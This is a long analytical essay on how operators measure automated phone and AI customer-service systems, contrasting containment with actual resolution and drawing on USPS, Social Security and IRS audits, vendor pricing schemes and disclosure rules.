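Overtrust may have been rare with older phone systems, as well as hard to see. Many only read out a balance or connected a call, and they often repeated the caller's request before acting on it. An AI voice agent that explains policies and promises to take action gives callers many more chances to believe something false, so the lack of evidence of overtrust from the 1990s and 2000s isn't very reassuring.

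### How to find the misled callers

An operator could settle much of this with its own recordings. Staff would take a random sample of calls that ended inside the automated system and check every answer against the company's policies and every promised action against its databases. They would then count those callers' later calls about the same matter over several months.

The overall rate of repeat calls barely changes when a system misleads a small share of callers. Suppose the system completes 1,000 calls and gives a plausible but wrong answer in 50 of them. If 10% of callers with correct answers call again, and 30% of those with wrong answers do, the operator receives 95 + 15 = 110 repeat calls. That is 11%, compared with 10% if every answer had been right, and a manager could easily attribute the difference to a busy month. A manager who first sorted the calls by accuracy would see that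 misled callers were three times as likely to call back.

Counting repeat calls would still miss the 35 misled callers who never called back. Some may have ignored the answer, and others may have acted on it without learning that it was wrong. Account records could help separate the two groups by showing, for example, who bought a ticket or let a deadline pass after the call. The operator could also phone the people it had misled, who would need the correction anyway.

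To distinguish overtrust from bad luck, the operator would have to vary what callers know. It could offer every caller a text message containing the written policy, and tell a random half how often the system gets that kind of question wrong. If the callers who were told opened the message much more often, the others were probably trusting the system too much. The operator could also compare how often callers check different kinds of answer. If they checked policy answers no more often than bank balances, even though the system was far less reliable on policy, their trust would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity.

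Researchers could plant wrong answers in a laboratory instead, where no one would lose a refund or take the wrong dose. But students paid to look up imaginary bus trips were more patient than real passengers, and participants with nothing at stake may believe the machine too readily or not bother to check its answers.

The same checks should cover calls that human agents handled. Agents make mistakes too, and a caller who gets a wrong answer from one may hang up just as satisfied. Without that comparison, an operator could find many misled callers and still not know whether people trust its machine more readily than its staff.

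## What the containment rate counts and what it hides

Many operators judge their automated phone systems by the containment rate, the share of calls that never go to a human agent. They use it because any phone system can count the calls it transfers, while checking a machine's answers takes staff time. A call counts as contained whether or not the caller got what they wanted.

### Four callers and four rates

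Suppose four people ring a delivery company's automated phone line. Ana asks where her parcel is, hears the right answer and hangs up. Ben can't find a menu option that fits his problem, so he gives up. Chloe hears that her parcel will come on Friday, which is wrong, and hangs up satisfied. Dev wants to claim for a damaged parcel, and the system sends him to a claims specialist, who settles it.

| Caller | Contained | Transferred | Abandoned | Resolved |
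|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (right answer) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben (gives up) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe (wrong answer) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dev (specialist) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Rate** | **75%** | **25%** | **25%** | **50%** |

The phone system contains three of the four calls but solves only Ana's problem. Only Dev's call lowers the containment rate, even though it was routed correctly.

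If the company adds a menu option for Ben's problem and he gets his answer, resolution rises to 75% but containment stays the same. If it instead removes the route to the claims desk and Dev hangs up, containment rises to 100% and resolution falls to 25%.

More generally, suppose a system takes *N* calls and transfers *T* of them. The transfer rate is *T*/*N* and the containment rate is 1 − *T*/*N*, so one can rise only if the other falls. The contained calls consist of *S* that the machine solves, *G* in which the caller gives up, and *W* in which the caller finishes without a real solution, as Chloe did. If agents solve another *H* calls, and *Q* callers hang up while waiting for an agent, then:

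containment rate = (*S* + *G* + *W*) / *N*

resolution rate = (*S* + *H*) / *N*

abandonment rate = (*G* + *Q*) / *N*

Containment can therefore rise through more resolution (a larger *S*) or more abandonment (a larger *G*). The next table shows two ways an invented company could raise its containment rate from 60% to 75%, assuming for simplicity that nobody hangs up in the queue.

| Per 100 calls | Before | Company hides the "agent" option | Machine learns a new task |
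|---|---|---|---|
| Machine solves the problem | 50 | 52 | 65 |
| Caller gives up | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| System transfers the call | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Agent solves the problem | 36 | 22 | 22 |
| **Containment rate** | **60%** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Resolution rate** | **86%** | **74%** | **87%** |

A manager who looked only at containment couldn't tell the two changes apart. Adding the abandonment rate would help, but it wouldn't detect Chloe's case. It could also count Ana as a failure if she hangs up as soon as she hears the answer and the system treats any hang-up before its closing message as abandonment.

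### The Postal Service's 78%

The US Postal Service's customer line took more than 90 million calls in the 2020 fiscal year. According to *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), an audit by the service's inspector general, the line's containment rate rose from 62% in fiscal 2018 to 78% between October 2020 and May 2021, against a target of 80%.

The Postal Service counted every call that didn't go to an agent as contained, even if the caller hung up without an answer. Its system recorded whether callers stayed for a thank-you message at the end, and most contained calls ended before that message. Some of those callers had what they needed and others had given up, but the Postal Service had no measure that distinguished them. The auditors concluded that it was overstating its containment rate, though they couldn't say by how much.

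"General inquiries" made up nearly half of all calls and had a containment rate of 93%, the highest of any category the auditors list. But the system labelled every call a general inquiry until the caller chose something more specific, so someone who hung up at the main menu would presumably have stayed in that category and counted as a success.

Containment was 90% for post office lookups, 72% for package tracking and 56% for address changes, but often below 5% for calls that needed a specialist. The auditors regarded transfers to specialists as a good sign because the callers were reaching someone more likely to help. An operator that tried to contain 80% of every kind of call would have to block some of these transfers.

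Still, containment rose within individual types of call, so a change in what people called about explains only part of the overall rise. Containment went from 48% to 72% for tracking calls and rose by 12 to 19 percentage points for redelivery, mail holds and changes of address. The Postal Service had been working on its tracking menus and also let callers create service requests without an agent.

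The auditors estimated that containing nearly 12 million tracking calls saved close to $69 million in fiscal 2020. They multiplied the number of calls by $5.91, the cost of an agent spending nearly seven and a half minutes on a tracking call at about 79 cents a minute. They noted that agents got the harder questions, so the contained calls might have taken an agent less time.

The estimate also assumes that a contained call replaces a call to an agent. Suppose Ben gives up on two calls and reaches an agent on his third. The log shows two contained calls and one transfer, a containment rate of 67%. The auditors' method would count $11.82 in savings from the two contained calls, even though the company paid for the same agent conversation it would have had if it had transferred Ben at once.

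### What 78% could mean for 100 callers

The Postal Service surveyed callers who had completed a path through the automated system. In fiscal 2020, nearly four in ten respondents said the system had not resolved their issue, and 26% were "very dissatisfied".

Combining this with the later containment rate gives a rough estimate. Of 100 calls, the system contains 78 and transfers 22. If 40% of the contained callers still had their problem, the system solved the problem in about 47 calls and left it unsolved in about 31.

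This is only an illustration, because the survey and the containment rate cover different years. The survey was also voluntary, and it had about 694,000 respondents, fewer than one for every hundred calls. People with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. If only 20% of all contained callers left without a solution, the machine solved 62 of the 78.

The number of solved problems could be even lower, because the survey missed people who gave up partway through the menus. If 10 of the 78 did so, and 40% of the remaining 68 had no solution, the machine solved only 41 problems. Someone like Chloe, who didn't yet know that her answer was wrong, would also have reported her problem as solved.

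In the same survey, the share of respondents who were very or mostly satisfied rose from 44% in fiscal 2019 to 57% in fiscal 2020. More people found the system easy to use, and fewer had called several times about the same thing. At least part of the rise in containment was probably a real improvement, because these figures should have worsened if the Postal Service had achieved it mainly by trapping people in menus.

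Higher containment can also help callers the machine can't serve, by shortening the queue. In 2017, 19 million callers to the USPS line tried to speak to an agent and only 11.5 million succeeded, after an average wait of more than 13 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *USPS Call Center Debacle*. The other 7.5 million would have been better off if more people with simple questions had got answers from the machine.

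Satisfaction scores can also hide differences between automated systems and agents. The Postal Service combined its survey about the automated system with one of people who had spoken to an agent, giving the automated system 75% of the weight. It dropped the weights in fiscal 2021. USPS OIG calculated that this change alone would have raised the 2020 score from 60.03 to 61.90. Given the number of responses to each survey, those two combined scores imply separate scores of about 57 for the automated system and 69 for the agents.

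The auditors still considered it essential to maximise containment because transfers cost so much, but they recommended measuring calls that the system completed separately from calls that people abandoned while using it. The Postal Service agreed and promised the new reports by the end of 2022.

### Social Security's automated calls

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, received about 94 million calls on its national phone line in the 2025 fiscal year. An audit by the agency's inspector general, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), sorts these calls by outcome.

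| Outcome | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled the call | 33 million | 35% |
| Abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| Busy message | 3 million | 3% |

About 25 million calls ended without any service. The "abandoned" calls include some that callers didn't give up on, because the agency offers to ring people back and counts a call as abandoned if it hasn't done so by the end of the day, when it cancels any remaining callbacks.

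These figures yield several containment rates. Automation handled 37% of all calls, or 51% of those the agency counts as served. Counting every call that no employee handled as contained gives 65%, but that includes the 25 million calls that got no service.

Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month under the old system in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month under the new one in fiscal 2025. The new system had a chatbot that answered 74 common questions. Some of the increase may come from the way the agency counted. Until April 2025 it counted automated responses instead of calls, so a person who asked about two things was counted twice. Double counting is unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold increase, but the auditors didn't check the 2024 figures.

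The agency served 65% more callers than the year before. Together, the figures imply that employees handled about 37.5 million calls in 2024 and 33 million in 2025, so automation accounts for the entire increase. Whether more callers got help therefore depends on what happened in the automated calls. For the number of successful calls to rise, automation had to help in at least 23% of the calls it handled, assuming that everyone the agency counted as served in 2024 got help and so did everyone who spoke to an employee in 2025. That threshold seems low, but nobody has measured whether the system met it.

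Unlike the Postal Service, the agency separately counts people who hang up inside the automated system, and it recorded 3.8 million between May and September 2025. But the count covers only callers who neither gave a response nor completed a task, so someone who asked a question, heard an irrelevant answer and hung up would apparently count as served.

An exchange that AARP published shows how this could happen. Its tester asked the phone bot how to estimate a Social Security benefit. The bot recommended the agency's website in general terms and added, "If you're finished, feel free to hang up." The tester repeated the question and learned that the website could provide an estimate. A caller who hung up at the first invitation would not have learned this.

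Senators complained about a more basic fault in a letter quoted by Government Executive (2025), saying the bot was disconnecting people before it had answered their questions. A spokesperson for the agency replied that the bot matches callers' words to frequently asked questions and doesn't compose its own answers. That rules out some kinds of invented answer, but the bot can still match the wrong question.

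A survey could have shown how often these things happened, but the agency didn't offer its post-call survey to people who dealt only with automation. Among those who spoke to an employee and answered the survey, 87% said the agency resolved their issue on the first contact, but that figure leaves out all 35 million automated calls. People could comment on automation through a form on the agency's website, but they had to find it themselves, and it covered every kind of service.

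### Accurate figures and long waits

The auditors recalculated the Social Security Administration's monthly figures and found that its published phone statistics were accurate and that its service had improved during the year. The agency announced the findings in a press release titled *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

Critics replied that accurate figures could still mislead. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) explains the dispute over the agency's "average speed of answer" of about 16 minutes. The agency recorded a wait of zero for anyone who accepted a callback when first offered one. Callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited 59 minutes on average.

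Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold, and they made 23.8 million callbacks. Counting 59 minutes for each call in the first group and zero for each callback gives an average wait of about 17 minutes, close to the published figure. But people who chose a callback waited 109 minutes for it. Including that time raises the average to about 95 minutes, although waiting for the phone to ring is less of a burden than listening to hold music.

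Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the audit, accused agency head Frank Bisignano of lying about wait times. She pointed out that tens of millions of callers couldn't get help by phone. Bisignano had told lawmakers that the agency changed which figures it published to avoid discouraging people from calling. In July 2025 it removed the average wait for a callback and all but a few of the other figures.

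The improvement appears even in the figures that critics prefer. The average time on hold rose from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 100 in January 2025, then fell to 19 by September. Automation may have helped by taking calls out of the queue. But in July the agency also began assigning about 1,000 people from its local offices to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes that month. SSA OIG didn't examine how this affected service in those offices.

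Before the audit, Martin O'Malley, a former head of the agency, raised the critics' strongest point about automation. He suspected that the agency was counting a call as answered when someone hung up after hearing a recording or after a chatbot had sent them in circles, according to The Senior Citizens League's *Social Security Announces Service Improvements, But Questions Remain*. The audit doesn't refute this, because it confirmed that the agency had counted calls according to its own definitions but didn't test whether the automated answers had helped anyone.

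### The IRS and a measure based on resolution

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses "voicebots" that respond to callers' spoken questions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, reported that 69.7 million callers dealt with a voicebot in fiscal 2025. About 34.3 million went on to a human agent. On the simplest definition, which counts all the other callers as contained, the containment rate was 51%.

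The IRS reported a containment rate of 2.98% for the voicebots run by its small-business division. Either almost everyone who called those lines needed a person, which is plausible for people with tax debts, or the IRS counted only calls in which the voicebot completed a task.

For its other automated services, the IRS reported a "level of service" of 70.5%. This measure includes calls that employees answered as well as those that voicebots completed. Its formula covers people who hang up while waiting for an employee, but apparently not those who give up on a voicebot before joining the queue. The IRS would therefore leave Ben out of its calculation, while the Postal Service would have counted him as a success.

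Between January and August 2025, 49% of callers who answered a question about the refund-tracking voicebot said it wasn't helpful, as did 60% of those who answered about the voicebot for tracking amended returns. Some may have been unhappy about a late refund rather than the voicebot, but a yes-or-no question can't distinguish the two.

The Taxpayer Advocate asked the IRS to adopt a measure for voicebots and chatbots that included service quality and whether they had resolved the taxpayer's issue. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS answered that it already had surveys, which covered whether people were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it had helped with their issue.

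The last of those questions comes close to what the Advocate wanted. But the Advocate replied that satisfaction surveys don't show why a call failed, and that the IRS also needed a measure of quality. The recommendation is now closed and listed as "partially adopted".

The IRS also planned a new overall measure, the Customer Response Rate, for October 2026. It adds the calls and live chats that employees answer to the paper cases they close, and divides the total by everything that came in. The IRS calls the result the percentage of inquiries "resolved", so an answered call counts as resolved even if the problem wasn't solved. The Advocate warned that the measure needed to include whether the taxpayer's issue was actually resolved.

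A low containment rate doesn't guarantee good service, because reaching a person often doesn't solve the caller's problem. In fiscal 2024, IRS employees transferred about 33% of calls to another employee without resolving them, according to *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Some of those transfers were necessary, for example when a caller needed an interpreter. In a separate check of 200 calls during the 2025 filing season, TIGTA found critical shortcomings in 52, as reported in the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service Shows Need for the Taxpayer Assistance*.

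The Taxpayer Advocate Service found in 2024 that most large call centres, public and private, already used measures of resolution such as first contact resolution, the share of problems solved without a further call. But the version that TIGTA describes does not count a call as resolved if an employee has to transfer it, so a general agent who rightly passed Dev to a claims specialist would have failed on this measure.

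### What the IRS's chat data recorded

In June 2026 the same inspector general, TIGTA, published *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, an audit of text chat at the IRS's collections department, which deals with unpaid taxes and missing returns. Taxpayers there start with a chatbot and can then ask for an employee. The audit didn't test the department's voicebots, but it shows how unreliable a count of resolved cases can be.

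At the end of each live chat, the employee was supposed to choose one of three codes. One code, "resolved or deflected", covered both taxpayers whose question the employee had answered and those sent to another part of the IRS. But if the employee told a taxpayer to phone the collections department itself, the chat counted as unresolved. Two taxpayers whose questions went unanswered could therefore be counted differently, depending on where the employee sent them.

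The auditors classed 46% of chats in 2023 and 2024 as resolved and 54% as unresolved. Their count included almost 137,000 chats that taxpayers left before reaching an employee, which the IRS ignored when it assessed performance. Without those chats, the resolved share rises to 58%.

Even these percentages are approximate. The records contained 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats, because some employees had picked several codes and others none. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, though the software allowed only three. The IRS agreed that the figure was wrong and suggested that employees were forgetting to close finished chats.

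IRS officials had credited the chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines, but the auditors found that the IRS had never analysed whether this was true. They also typed 53 terms into the chatbot, and in 44 cases it either didn't recognise the term or gave an inadequate reply. It didn't recognise "Debit Card", for example. Someone who failed to get an answer and gave up on paying that day would also have reduced demand on the phones.

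The chatbot ended its conversations by asking whether the information had been helpful, then thanked people and told them the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they did not collect or review the answers. The IRS later told the Taxpayer Advocate that it already gathered survey data from its chatbots. Both statements may be true, since different parts of the IRS run different chatbots. The IRS agreed to all nine of the auditors' recommendations and has asked its supplier to let people add written comments to the collections chatbot's survey.

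## Why operators favour containment over caller benefit

Many callers think that companies install phone menus for the companies' own benefit. People surveyed for *What's wrong with IVR self-service* (2008) believed this, and a simple argument suggests they were right:

1. Agents' time is the main cost of answering calls.
2. Callers' time costs the operator nothing.
3. Operators judge managers by how much agent time they save.
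4. So managers set up phone systems to keep callers away from agents, even when callers lose more than the operator gains.

The three premises hold in many call centres, but each has exceptions that give an operator reason to let callers through.

### What agents and callers cost

*Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit* (Peterson and Suhm, 2005), a Verizon patent filed in 2002, estimates that agents cost a call centre at least four times as much as everything else combined. *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities* (Agarwal, Encinas Fernandez and colleagues, 2020), from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that calls cost a utility with two million customers $20 million to $40 million a year.

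Saving agent time doesn't always save money, though. An agent who finishes a call nine seconds sooner still gets paid for the whole hour, so the operator saves money only if it can employ fewer people or avoid hiring more. When the machine fails to handle a call, it may just have delayed the agent's work. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* states that many phone systems don't reduce call-centre costs, although McKinsey has an interest in finding systems that need fixing.

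Callers' time also costs the operator something, because the operator often pays for the line while they listen to menus. It loses more when annoyed customers take their business elsewhere. Speech Technology's *Encouraging Good VUI Design* warned that long menus with no easy way to reach an agent make customers feel that the company is wasting their time to save money, which doesn't help the company in the long run. A 2017 survey by Arizona State University estimated that badly handled complaints put more than $300 billion of future sales at risk, according to Star Tribune's *Your call is important to us* (2020).

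Companies don't always lose the sales that bad service puts at risk, because customers with few alternatives may complain but stay. In *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), the marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu point out that United Airlines had no noticeable loss of market share after a widely watched video showed a passenger being dragged off a plane.

### What counted as a good phone system

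Peterson and Suhm wrote that most call centres focus on minimising operating costs, and their patent describes an evaluation suited to managers with that aim. It measures the agent time a phone system saves compared with sending every call straight to an agent. An analyst sorts calls by the tasks the machine completed, such as taking an account number or reading out a balance, and estimates how long an agent would have needed for those tasks. If *f* is the share of calls of each type and *b* is the number of agent seconds saved on each, then:

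average saving per call = *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + …

In one example, a caller who enters an account number and hears some useful information before reaching an agent saves 55 seconds of agent time. Only 1% of calls fit that description, so they add about half a second to the average saving. Across all 3,636 calls, the system saved an average of 13.4 seconds per call.

The machine fully handled 2% of those calls, while 18.7% of callers gave up without getting anything useful. A containment rate counts these abandoned calls as successes, whereas Peterson and Suhm's measure scores them zero. A caller who gives up after five minutes therefore scores the same as one whom the machine passes straight to an agent.

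The measure also leaves out how long callers spend on the phone. Even its penalty for sending a call to the wrong agent covers only the agent's wasted time.

At one call centre, a redesigned touch-tone menu raised the agent time saved per call from 17 to 26 seconds. With 15 million calls a year and agents costing 52 cents a minute, the extra nine seconds saved about $1.17 million a year. Callers probably benefited too, because the new menu was better at taking account numbers and giving out information. But if it had also added 30 seconds to every call, callers would have lost 125,000 hours a year to save 37,500 hours of agents' time. The redesign would have scored the same in the evaluation, even though the operator would have gained only $9.36 for every hour callers lost.

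The inventors cared whether people could use the system. Suhm and Peterson (2001), in *Evaluating commercial touch-tone and speech-enabled telephone voice user interfaces*, proposed a single measure for comparing phone systems. In the patent, they argue that agent time saved reflects usability as well as cost, because the machine saves time only when callers complete a task. Peterson and colleagues also aim to address both usability and cost in the companion patent.

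Their other tools revealed problems that the total could hide. One diagram of 4,319 calls through a menu showed that 86% of the callers who reached a backup method of identifying themselves either gave up or went to an agent. Another showed that callers waiting for a transfer typically lost patience within 90 seconds.

Peterson and Suhm wanted to give managers a business case for fixing such problems, so they expressed callers' difficulties in seconds of agent time. This was a sensible way to persuade a cost-conscious manager to pay for a better menu, but it gave the manager no reason to fix a problem that hurt callers without taking up agents' time. Even their case for offering speech recognition to older and disabled callers rests partly on saving agent time, because people who find the keypad difficult may pretend to have a rotary phone to reach an agent.

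McKinsey's advice to utilities also treated containment as a goal. Agarwal and colleagues recommended judging new menus by their containment rate, by how many callers they identified and by how much they reduced calls to agents. They promised that improvements could cut total call-centre costs by 10 to 30% in three to six months, but the end of their article gives the same range for the fall in the number of calls. They didn't name the utilities behind these figures or describe a comparison group, so the figures show what McKinsey was selling but don't establish that utilities achieved it.

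McKinsey's general article on phone systems is more critical of containment, noting that many organisations track only the containment rate and that most systems are designed only to reduce the number of calls reaching agents. Some companies also measure caller satisfaction. The article describes a North American financial institution that raised containment by 2 to 5% and caller satisfaction by 10 to 25% for the types of call it redesigned. If those figures are right, operators need not sacrifice one to improve the other.

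### When hassle is profitable

In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019), Dukes and Zhu offer a less innocent explanation, in which the company benefits from making claims harder to pursue. In their model, first-level staff can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to take the claim to a manager, which takes time and patience.

In a simplified version, first-level staff can refund $20, a manager pays every valid claim in full, and customers would give up $30 to avoid the trouble of reaching the manager. A customer owed $40 takes the first offer because persisting would gain them only another $20, while a customer owed $100 persists to gain another $80. The company saves $20 on the smaller claim without refusing any customer who insists.

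The same obstacle discourages false claims. Suppose the manager catches half of them. Someone who invents a $70 claim would gain only $25 on average by going to the manager, which isn't worth the trouble, while an honest customer who is owed $70 can expect another $50 and goes ahead. An earlier presentation, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), described the aim as minimising payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints.

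Dukes and Zhu argue that some companies would profit from making complaints difficult even if it cost nothing to make them easy. For these companies, any saving on agents' wages is an extra benefit.

The evidence that companies do this deliberately is weaker than the case that it could be profitable. Starting in 2015, Dukes and Zhu studied customer service at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and interviewed call-centre managers. One Indian call centre for a seller of language-learning products didn't let its first-level staff give refunds. Customers who insisted had to ring the American headquarters during business hours. But Zhu told Star Tribune that they had relied on anecdotes and published reports, and had not measured customer service across industries. A company might also limit refunds to prevent mistakes by junior staff.

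In The Conversation, Dukes and Zhu argue that phone menus and time on hold deter customers in the same way as an employee who can't give refunds. Fortune (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which customers go through an automated system and then reach a person who can't authorise a refund. The customer service writer Amas Tenumah calls this "friction". If Dukes and Zhu are right, customers who find these steps hardest will get the least money back. They expect this to affect older people and some minority groups, but they haven't measured refunds by group.

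Their theory applies only to calls where the company might have to pay out. A bank doesn't save on refunds by making it hard for customers to hear their account balance. The IRS's collections chatbot didn't recognise "Debit Card", probably because of neglect, since the agency had good reason to help people pay their taxes.

### A convenient measure with a target attached

Containment can also harm callers without anyone intending it. The containment rate is an easy substitute for counting the problems a machine solves, and it works reasonably well as long as most callers who don't reach an agent have got their answer. Setting a target for the rate makes it a less reliable measure, because managers may unknowingly meet the target through changes that make more callers give up.

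Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest post by the software company CallMiner, compares this with the older practice of judging agents by call length. Managers earned bonuses for keeping calls short, so agents rushed customers and disconnected complicated calls. The comparison is plausible, but the post gives no data, and CallMiner sells tools for measuring customer service in other ways.

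The post also describes a chatbot that agreed a subscription's end date looked wrong, but kept repeating the same explanation until the customer demanded to speak to a person. The writer suspects that a containment target caused this, but a badly written transfer rule could have produced the same conversation.

### How containment can help other callers

Keeping some callers away from agents can greatly shorten the wait for the rest. Suppose a help desk has one agent who can handle ten calls an hour and receives an average of nine. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 54 minutes. If a machine solves the problem for one of those nine callers, and the remaining calls are no longer than before, the average wait falls to 24 minutes. But if the operator then cuts the agent's hours, waits can grow again.

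Agarwal and colleagues similarly argued to utilities that automating simple requests would free agents for larger problems such as gas leaks. In their example of a typical utility, about 2% of calls are emergencies, so the utility could also help those callers by moving them to the front of the queue.

A better example of a change benefiting both callers and the operator comes from a utility that had asked every caller for an account number and the last four digits of their social security number, even to report a downed power line. Most callers didn't complete this step. When the utility dropped the requirement for calls that didn't need it, containment rose by 2 to 3% and call volume fell by up to 5%, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

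### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations can all be true of one company, but they predict different things.

| What to check | Deliberate hassle | Poor measure | Shared efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where callers meet obstacles | Mainly refunds and other costly claims | Any call the machine handles badly | Rarely on calls that need a person |
| What happens when agents are idle | Obstacles stay | Obstacles stay until managers notice | Callers get through quickly |
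| How managers respond to evidence of unsolved calls | They keep obstacles that reduce payouts | They change the system | They already use it to make improvements |
| What happens to callers' total time | It rises | It may rise or fall | It falls |

An operator could test whether its phone system keeps refunds from callers who are owed them. When it has idle agents, it could send a random half of refund callers straight to someone who can approve their claims and leave the rest in the usual system. If the direct route led to more valid refunds, the usual system had been keeping money from people who were owed it. A company that saw this result and kept the system unchanged could no longer blame the unpaid refunds on a poor measure. Repeating the test with balance enquiries would show how much of the difference came from easier access to help.

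Outsiders have only hints about operators' motives. The Seattle Times's 2006 advice to choose the sales option for a quicker answer suggests that companies gave priority to calls that brought in money. It doesn't show that they delayed refund calls on purpose, because a company short of agents might answer its most profitable calls first.

Public agencies adopt similar measures even without a profit motive. The Postal Service had a containment target, and like the IRS and the Social Security Administration, it counted successful contacts in ways that didn't show whether people had got help. Futurum's *Zendesk Bets on Autonomous AI Agents & Outcome Pricing* reports that a motor-vehicle agency using Zendesk's customer-service software resolved 70% of enquiries automatically within three days. That figure comes from an early customer deployment, but it shows that public agencies also use automation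 rates as a sign of success.

Refund savings therefore can't be the whole explanation for containment targets. Agencies have limited budgets and their callers can't switch to a competitor, so they may face even more pressure than companies to save agent time. The Postal Service agreed to separate completed calls from abandoned ones after its auditors objected, which suggests a poor measure more than a deliberate attempt to deter callers.

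### Paying AI vendors by result

Many companies now buy AI customer service under contracts that charge for each success, so the vendor's income depends on what counts as a success. Intercom priced its AI assistant, Fin, at $0.99 per resolution. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe had contacted the delivery company through Fin, and Ben had left after getting an irrelevant answer. The company would have owed Intercom $2.97 for three resolutions, although only Ana's problem was solved. A vendor paid per resolution can gain from the same silent failures that raise an operator's containment rate.

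The contract also gives the operator a new reason to look for those failures, because the operator pays for each one. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's user forum, the customer bosbeest complained about how Intercom assumed conversations were resolved. Intercom then admitted it had wrongly told customers they wouldn't pay if an employee replied after Fin. Bosbeest said the money was no longer the problem and wanted the assumption itself corrected.

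According to a post in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom removes the charge if the customer reopens the same conversation, even in a later billing period. The post's question is what happens when the customer returns through another channel instead. If someone gets a bad answer in chat and then phones the company, the two contacts could be recorded as a successful chat and an unrelated call.

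Intercom has since moved to charging for "outcomes". It counts an outcome when Fin completes an action the operator set it up to perform. The operator can include a human agent in the process, so a planned handover doesn't have to count as a failure. That reduces the incentive to avoid transfers, but Intercom still counts an assumed resolution when a customer leaves without asking for more help. These terms cover chat and email, and Intercom quotes prices for its phone service separately.

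For messaging, Zendesk already counted a resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if another AI check found the answer relevant, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. It tightened the terms again in May 2026. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reported that customers would pay only for successful resolutions, which Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* describes as verified resolutions.

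Robylon (2026), a rival vendor, explains that Zendesk now separates verified resolutions from "contained" ones and doesn't charge for the latter, or for conversations where the AI helps but a person finishes the job. Zendesk therefore no longer earns money directly from unverified containment. However, verification still relies on a second language model, and a model that sees only the conversation would have trouble catching Chloe's wrong delivery date. The operator also still saves an agent's time when an unverified conversation never reaches one.

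CallMiner prefers charging for use because the operator then pays for every minute the bot wastes and has a reason to transfer callers sooner. But a vendor paid by the minute has less reason to make its bot quick. Under either contract, wasting callers' time costs the vendor money only if the operator writes that into the terms or moves its business elsewhere.

### Two companies that changed course

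Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union replied that call numbers were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary, and let the affected staff keep them.

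If the union was right about the overtime, the bank had counted the calls the bot took without checking whether agents had less to do. That mistake would have hurt the bank as well as its callers. The bank reversed its decision during a union challenge, so it isn't clear that it would have done so on the evidence alone.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, so containment wasn't its only measure. Even so, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

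Klarna kept its automated assistant when it started rehiring human agents. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the rehiring. The company seems to have decided that it had made human agents too hard to reach, while still expecting the assistant to handle most of the work.

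## Rules on disclosure, reaching a person and measuring results

Some operators will keep callers away from human agents as long as doing so is profitable. Lawmakers, regulators and auditors have proposed three remedies, each for a different failure. An operator could technically comply with any of them and still defeat the remedy's purpose.

| What the operator must do | Failure it addresses | How to comply and defeat the purpose |
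|---|---|---|
| Tell callers they are talking to a machine | Callers believe wrong answers | Mention a "digital assistant" in a long greeting, then give every answer with equal confidence |
| Give callers a route to a person | Callers get stuck with a machine that can't help | Offer an agent in the main menu, then leave callers in an endless queue |
| Measure how many problems get solved | Success figures include callers who gave up | Treat silence as success, or look for repeat calls for only a day |

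One remedy can't replace another. Ben needed a person, because he had given up on the delivery company's menu when no option fitted his problem, but Chloe had no reason to ask for one, because she believed the wrong delivery date she had just heard.

### Telling callers they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply conversational AI to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but didn't change the substance of the transparency duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes, which gave companies less than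 two weeks to apply them.

This duty falls on the supplier of the AI system, so a bank that buys a voice agent needs the supplier to build in the announcement. A touch-tone menu that follows fixed rules probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, but few callers would mistake one for a person. The exception for obvious cases should matter less as voices improve, because a company can hardly argue that callers will recognise a machine designed to sound human.

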